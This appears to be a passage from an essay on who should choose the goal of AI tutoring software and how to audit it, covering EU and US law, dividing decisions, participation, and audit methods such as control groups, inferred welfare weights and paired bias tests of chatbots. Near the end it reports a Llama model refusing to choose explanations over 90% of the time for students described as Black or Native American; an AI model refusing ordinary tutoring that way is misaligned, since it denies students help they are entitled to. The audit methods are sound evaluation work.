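The European Union's AI Act classes some educational software as high-risk, such as systems that decide admissions, judge what level of education a person should get, watch for cheating in exams, or evaluate learning, including when the results steer what the student does next. An adaptive tutor that uses a student's answers to choose the next task probably belongs in the last group, but a chatbot that only answers the student's questions may not.

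The Act's main duties for high-risk systems in education were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to delay them until 2 December 2027. A separate ban on software that infers pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

Once the duties apply, developers will have to keep technical documents that include "what the system is designed to optimise for". This comes close to requiring a stated objective, but the documents are for regulators, and parents have no general right to see them. A developer could also comply by writing that the tutor maximizes each pupil's predicted mastery, since the Act doesn't require a goal across learners or specify which one would be acceptable. It does require a design that lets people oversee and overrule the system. England is outside the EU, so the Act affects its programme only through suppliers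 that also sell in the EU.

American law comes closer to setting a goal, but the goal applies to states and schools. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires each state to set long-term targets for test results and graduation, for all pupils and for groups such as poorer pupils, racial groups, pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Targets for groups that are behind must take into account the faster progress those groups need to narrow the gaps. A company that sells tutoring software doesn't have to state how its product serves those targets.

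Disability law sets a more individual standard. In *Board of Education v. Rowley* (1982), a case about a deaf pupil, the Supreme Court held that schools don't have to maximize each disabled child's potential. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), it required schools to offer a programme reasonably likely to let the child make progress appropriate to the child's circumstances. This standard resembles the modest duty to keep every child learning something worthwhile.

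American discrimination law mostly limits how a school can pursue its goal. A school would probably break the law if it chose pupils for extra tutoring by race, but normally not if it chose them by earlier test scores. Software that unintentionally serves one racial group badly is harder to challenge. Since 2001, individuals have been unable to sue over unintended effects under the main law on race in federally funded schools, and in April 2025 the president told federal agencies to give these cases low priority. In England, the Equality Act covers race, sex and disability but not poverty, so the tutoring programme's focus on pupils eligible for free school meals is a political choice that a later government could drop.

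None of these laws requires anyone to tell Ana's parents how much her progress counts in the tutor's objective. A school or government could require this disclosure in a contract, which would be quicker than waiting for new legislation.

### A way to divide the decisions

No single candidate has a good claim to every decision, but each has a good claim to some of them. One workable division is:

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits it |
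|---|---|---|
| How much each pupil's gains count when pupils share money or tutors' time | A public body, such as a school board or ministry | Discrimination law and a duty to publish reasons |
| Who gets help in today's lesson | The teacher, starting from the software's suggestion | A short record of why the teacher departed from it |
| What a pupil works on in free time | The pupil and parents, with more say for older pupils | Safety rules |
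| Hints, stopping rules and other default settings | The developer | Disclosure of the objective, and settings the school can change |

Suppose a school board decides that Ana's points count double. On the invented learning curves, she gets 8.3 of the tutor's 12 hours. Ana falls ill one week, so the teacher gives her hour to Ben and writes down why. Ben's parents let him use the practice software at home for algebra. The developer has told the school that the software ends practice at a 95% estimate of mastery, and the school raises that threshold for skills Ana will need next year.

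Few board members could say whether they want ε to be 1 or 2, so staff can instead show them several ways to divide the hours, with the expected total gain and final gap for each. Staff can then work out the weights from the division the board picks. The board should also see how uncertain the forecast gains are, because a different forecast could change its choice.

Teachers' overrides can undermine the policy. If most overrides move time from Ana to Ben, the official weight of 2 has little effect. Banning overrides would be worse, since the software has no way to detect that Ana is ill. A school can review the recorded reasons each term and decide whether the teachers or the weights need to change.

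Families can also undo some of what the board intends. Ben's parents may respond to his smaller share by hiring a tutor. The board has no authority to stop them and shouldn't try, but it can consider the growing gap when it next divides the public hours. Some people will object that Ben's school owes him the same help whatever his parents buy. The board should answer them openly instead of hiding the rule in a software setting.

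### Who takes part in choosing

Holstein and Doroudi argue that more people should help design educational AI, including teachers, pupils and communities with little influence. People affected by a tutor notice problems its designers miss. For example, a pupil who shares a phone with two brothers can explain why a daily target of 30 minutes won't work. A family that loses some shared tutoring is also more likely to accept the decision if it had a fair chance to argue against it.

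Critics doubt that participation usually gives people much power. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation washing", in which a company consults people and then uses their involvement to make its product look fair. They also point out that participants often do useful work without pay or recognition. Parents who can attend an evening meeting may also be the ones who already get the most help for their children, so an open invitation can tilt the goal further in Ben's favour.

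England's programme gives teachers and partner schools a large part in designing the tools and the benchmarks, but its announcements describe no role for pupils or parents in choosing the aim. Asking them to comment on a finished product would be too late to change its aim. Before it buys real tools, the government could instead pay a group of parents and older pupils, chosen by lot from schools with different intakes, to consider the two imaginary ones. The group might still disagree about whether a larger gain for everyone is worth a wider gap. Ministers would have to make the final decision, but they would know which goal they were choosing and who had argued against it.

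## How to audit the goal a tutor pursues

Suppose the school board has decided that Ana's points count double, and the company that schedules the human tutor's visits has agreed to follow that policy. Ana's parents can't tell from her screen whether it does. An outsider can check in five steps:

1. Get the objective in writing.
2. Record what each pupil receives, by prior attainment and by group.
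3. Report the average gain, the gap, the gain of the lowest fifth and the share of pupils who reach the standard, all together.
4. Compare the results with those of a randomly chosen group without the tutor.
5. Repeat the checks after each update.

### The written objective and the working one

A useful written objective specifies the outcome, the test that measures it, the pupils whose results count, and which pupil has priority when two of them need the same tutor.

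The auditor should also ask which figures the company uses to choose between versions of its software, because those choices shape the product whatever its written objective. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing a chatbot's instructions with 359 high-school students. With one of them, 28.1% of conversations led to an exercise, compared with 19.6% for the standard version. Adapting the instructions also shortened the longer conversations by about three turns. Developers have good reason to want these figures, but neither measures how much each student learned. A company that always chose the version with the best such figures would be pursuing engagement, even if its contract promised to close gaps.

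### What each pupil receives

For each pupil, the auditor needs the minutes of practice, the number of problems and hints, the minutes with a human tutor, and the name of the model that answered each question. The record should also show who initiated the help, since offering Ana ten hints is different from waiting for her to ask for them. Counts don't measure the quality of replies, so Xu scores the replies that premium and budget users get and reports the difference.

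The record should also include pupils who never log on. Suppose 30 of 100 weaker pupils use the software for 60 minutes a week, and 80 of 100 stronger pupils use it for 40. The weaker pupils appear to get more practice if only users are counted, but across all pupils they average 18 minutes a week and the stronger pupils average 32.

### Four results side by side

Suppose a year group is split into fifths by score and, for simplicity, everyone in a fifth has the same score. Without a tutor, the fifths would end the year with scores of 30, 45, 55, 65 and 80, and the standard is 60. The table shows four invented tutors. Gains are measured from the scores without a tutor, and the gap is the difference in score between the highest and lowest fifths.

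| Tutor | Gains, lowest fifth to highest | Average gain | Final gap | Lowest-fifth gain | Share reaching 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 7, 8, 8 | 6.0 | 56 | 2 | 60% |
| B | 1, 2, 2, 0, −7 | −0.4 | 42 | 1 | 40% |
| C | 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.2 | 45 | 6 | 40% |
| D | 0, 15, 5, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 50 | 0 | 80% |

Each tutor is the best on one measure, so each company could advertise a success. Tutor B has the smallest gap mainly because its strongest pupils learned less than they would have without it. Tutor D raises the share of pupils who reach the standard from 40% to 80% but does nothing for the lowest fifth. A school would learn very little if it let each company choose a single figure to report.

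### A group without the tutor

Some of the pupils who score lowest on a test had a bad day, and those pupils tend to do better next time without any help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose test scores have an SD of 15 points and a correlation of 0.8 between two tests. The lowest fifth on the first test would average 21 points below the mean on that test and about 17 below it on the second, even with no teaching. The highest fifth would fall back by the same amount, so the gap between the two groups would shrink from 42 points to about 34. The gap shrinks in the same way in a randomized control group, so subtracting the control group's results removes this effect.

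A control group can also reveal harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* appears to report the same Maryland trial that Barshay described. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in the online course system by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was larger for first-generation students.

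A school that doesn't want to deny any student the tutor can randomly assign students to start in September or January, then test everyone in December.

### Working out the weights

When pupils share a tutor, an auditor can infer the welfare weight on each pupil's gains from how the tutor's time is divided, as Deneus and Ooghe did for teachers. Suppose the logs show 8.3 hours for Ana and 3.7 for Ben. On the invented learning curves (3√h points for Ana and 4√h for Ben), Ana is gaining 0.52 points an hour at that split and Ben 1.04. If the tutor is maximizing the weighted total of points, Ana's points must count double, as the company promised.

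An auditor who wrongly assumed that both children gain equally from the same hours would get a different answer:

√(8.3 / 3.7) ≈ 1.5

That auditor would accuse the company of shortchanging Ana. If a school wanted only the highest average and gave Ana 4.3 hours and Ben 7.7, the same mistake would make it seem to count Ana's points at three-quarters of Ben's. If the gains were reversed, with Ana gaining 4√h and Ben 3√h, her 8.3 hours would imply a weight of only about 1.1. So the same log could reflect a strong priority for Ana or almost none, depending on who gains more from the tutor.

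Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a general method for this problem. They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school or the family saw a doctor regularly. The programme ranked households by a poverty score. The method treats the ranking as if it followed the value of helping each household:

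value = w × (g₁ + v₂g₂ + v₃g₃ + c)

Here w is the household's welfare weight, and the three g's are its gains in consumption, child health and school attendance. v₂ and v₃ set how much the health and attendance gains count compared with the consumption gain, and c is the value of paying the household even if nothing improves.

Because the programme had randomly chosen which of 506 villages joined first, the researchers could compare early villages with late ones and use machine learning to predict how much each kind of household benefited. They then searched for the weights that best reproduced the ranking of 6,642 households.

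Indigenous households ranked 47% higher than similar households, but they also gained much more consumption from the payments. After accounting for this, Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking was consistent with giving indigenous households 11.7% less weight (their standard error implies a range of about 4% to 19%). With equal weights, indigenous households would have ranked far higher still. The score the government adopted in 2003 implied roughly equal weights.

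For a tutoring programme, the ranking could be the software's list of which pupils a human tutor should visit first. The auditor would need a trial that included pupils near the bottom of the list, to find out how much they would gain from a visit. The auditor also has to choose which outcomes and characteristics to include in the model. If a company favours boys and the auditor leaves out sex, the favouritism may show up as a preference for some trait that boys more often have. The audit also needs a large sample. Even with thousands of households, estimates of how much weight PROGRESA's ranking gave to health and schooling were too imprecise to be much use.

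Designers, like teachers, can be wrong about who will gain. An auditor can recover the weights the designers built into the tutor by using the company's predicted gains in the calculation, then repeat it with measured gains to find the weights their choices produced in practice. If the two sets of weights differ, the company should correct its predictions before anyone argues about its values.

This calculation doesn't work for software that each child uses freely, because those hours don't involve a choice between them.

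### Paired tests of chatbots

A chatbot tutor may have no allocation rule to inspect, but an auditor can send it the same question twice, changing only the description of the student, and compare the replies. The reply should change if the description shows that the student understands less. It should stay the same if only the family's income changes, because that gives the tutor no information about what the student knows.

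Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested nine models this way with 27 characteristics, such as "low-income" and "female". In one task, the model chose among explanations of varying difficulty. In another, it wrote its own, and the researchers used three readability formulas to estimate the school grade the text suited. On average, income made the largest difference, and sex and race the smallest. The direction varied. GPT-4o picked harder news articles for disabled students than for others but wrote easier explanations for them. When it explained exchange rates, it gave the low-income student a story about swapping apples for oranges and treated the high-income student as someone who might be in international business.

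Real students have several characteristics at once. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 100 Indian and 100 American student profiles that combined income, disability, type of college and other traits. Explanations for the most and least privileged profiles differed in difficulty by up to 2.55 school grades. Income had a significant effect in every model (0.21 to 0.81 SD), while race and caste mostly had no significant effect by themselves. Single traits usually made a modest difference. For example, on entrance-exam problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations 0.43 grades harder for high-income Indian students than for low-income ones.

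A higher reading level doesn't mean a better explanation. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a model explained a circuit problem at grade 18.7 for a wealthy student at an elite college and at grade 8.4 for a poor, disabled student from a rural area. Both explanations subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get the voltage across the capacitor, which is wrong for alternating current (the answer is about 173 volts). Readability formulas measure only the length of words and sentences, so they can't detect the error.

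Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) scored the teaching itself in *EduFair-Bench*. They had five models tutor a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had a separate model judge whether each reply identified the student's mistake, withheld the answer and gave a useful next step. They then measured differences between groups on a scale from 0 (no consistent difference) to 1 (every difference favours the same group). The largest result, averaged over five aspects of teaching, was 0.28, from changing the student's first language in physics lessons with a DeepSeek model. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show which group got the better lesson.

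Developers made one of the five models by training another of the five further to teach well. In physics, the extra training made the model's tone when correcting mistakes more equal across groups, reducing the difference from 0.29 to 0.16. But the difference in its ability to recognize mistakes rose from 0.15 to 0.21. A company that reported only tone could truthfully claim an improvement while omitting the wider gap in recognizing mistakes.

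A student's stated achievement can affect feedback as much as their background. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 school essays, changing only what the prompt said about the writer. The comments were brief and mostly about errors when the prompt said the student fell short of academic standards, but the models suggested ways to develop the argument when it said the same essay came from a high achiever. For students described as learning English, the share of words typical of language correction rose from 4.9% of the words counted to 8.7%. So if Ana and Ben hand in identical essays, a tutor may offer Ben ideas while correcting Ana's spelling.

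The result also depends on how the auditor signals the student's group, so an auditor should try several cues. Tan and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects when they used only names. But in tests by Zhao and colleagues, a small Llama model that barely reacted to explicit labels reacted strongly to names in physics. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that every model it tested responded to implicit signs of gender, but only some responded to explicit ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group changed the replies in different ways and sometimes reversed the conclusion about bias.

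A chatbot that gave everyone the same reply would pass all these tests of background and still be a poor tutor for Ana. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 moments from real algebra practice and removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's past errors, to see whether the model's advice changed. Only one of 15 combinations of model and information showed a significant change, and chance would produce at least one such result about half the time even if the models ignored all the information. An audit needs both kinds of test because a good tutor should respond to Ana's errors but not to her parents' income.

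Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the figures are more useful for deciding what to look for than for judging how today's tutors behave. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in tests of how models select students, the size and even the direction of bias can differ between versions. A school can't run a year-long trial after each update, but it can repeat the paired tests overnight and check the logs a few weeks later.

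### Samples, scales and missing pupils

A trial large enough to show that a tutor works is usually too small to show whom it helps most. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. Suppose half of N pupils use the tutor and scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect, meaning its typical error from chance, is 2σ/√N. To compare weaker pupils with stronger ones, the researcher subtracts one estimate from another, each based on half the pupils, which doubles the standard error to 4σ/√N. If the difference between the groups is also half as large as the average effect, the ratio of effect to standard error falls to a quarter of what it was. Detecting the difference as reliably as the average effect then takes 4², or 16, times as many pupils.

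A trial needs about 350 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 SD. To have the same chance of detecting a 0.15 SD difference in effect between two equal-sized groups, it needs about 5,600 pupils, 16 times as many. It needs only 4 times as many if the difference is as large as the average effect, and no more than the original 350 if the difference is twice as large. The interval in the Taipei trial implies that it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 SD or more, two and a half times its average effect.

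Gelman adds that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 10% chance of detecting a difference between groups half that size. When such a difference reaches statistical significance, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. A company that searches its trials for a group that gained more will therefore tend to find exaggerated results.

Small samples can also make a fair tutor look biased. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 150 physics questions. With that many pairs and no real difference between groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.08 on their scale, ignoring direction, which is close to the 0.10 they treat as large enough to matter.

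The choice of scale can determine whether a gap shrinks or grows. If Ana goes from 40% to 50% on a test and Ben goes from 70% to 79%, the gap between them falls from 30 percentage points to 29, but rises from 1.25 to 1.32 in log odds. Both scales rank scores in the same order, and neither is obviously the right one.

*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) found the same problem in two large American surveys of children. The reading gap appeared to grow in the first years of school. Plausible changes of scale that preserved the children's order reversed that growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2013) tied scores to how much education people go on to get. The gap still seemed to grow quickly at first, but it was roughly constant after correction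 for measurement error. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results and check whether another reasonable scale changes the conclusion. Of the four results in the audit, only the share reaching the standard stays the same when the scale changes. Ceiling effects can also distort the gap.

Leaving out pupils who drop out can also reverse a finding. Suppose 40 of 100 weaker pupils and 10 of 100 stronger pupils give up and gain nothing. The remaining weaker pupils gain 10 points each, and the remaining stronger pupils gain 8. Among those who finished, the weaker pupils gained 2 points more. Among all pupils, the weaker ones gained 6 points on average and the stronger ones 7.2.

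An audit that uses paired tests should count refusals as results, because a student who is refused gets no help. Leaving them out can skew the comparison between groups, as dropout can in a study. Weissburg and colleagues found that one Llama model refused to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for students described as Black or Native American, and less than 20% of the time for every other group. They left these refusals out of their bias scores.

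Background data is often missing too, as it was for most pupils on Eedi, and pupils with complete records may differ from the rest. Schools usually hold this information even when the software company doesn't, and they can add it to the logs under code numbers instead of names.

### Who can run the audit

Anyone with ordinary student accounts can run paired tests, preferably without the company knowing which accounts belong to the auditor. Checking who gets help requires the company's logs and the school's earlier test scores. Measuring gains requires someone with the authority to choose at random who gets the tutor first, usually the school or district. The auditor also needs the date of every update, or the audit may average results from different versions of the tutor.

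Companies can audit their own software more cheaply than anyone else can, but they have a reason to publish the measure on which they do well. Some are frank about the limits of their checks. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, by the tutoring provider UPchieve, found no statistically significant bias in scores from AI models, yet warned that top models "may pass tests of racism but still bias results". Zhao and colleagues also say a tutor that passes their benchmark may still treat real students unequally.

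Outside researchers have less reason to favor the product, but they depend on the company for logs. Before it pays, a district can require access to those logs in the contract and specify the four results it wants and the test that will measure them. Few districts have 5,600 pupils using the same tutor in the same grade, so districts that buy the same software would have to run the trial together to find out whether it helps Ana more than Ben.
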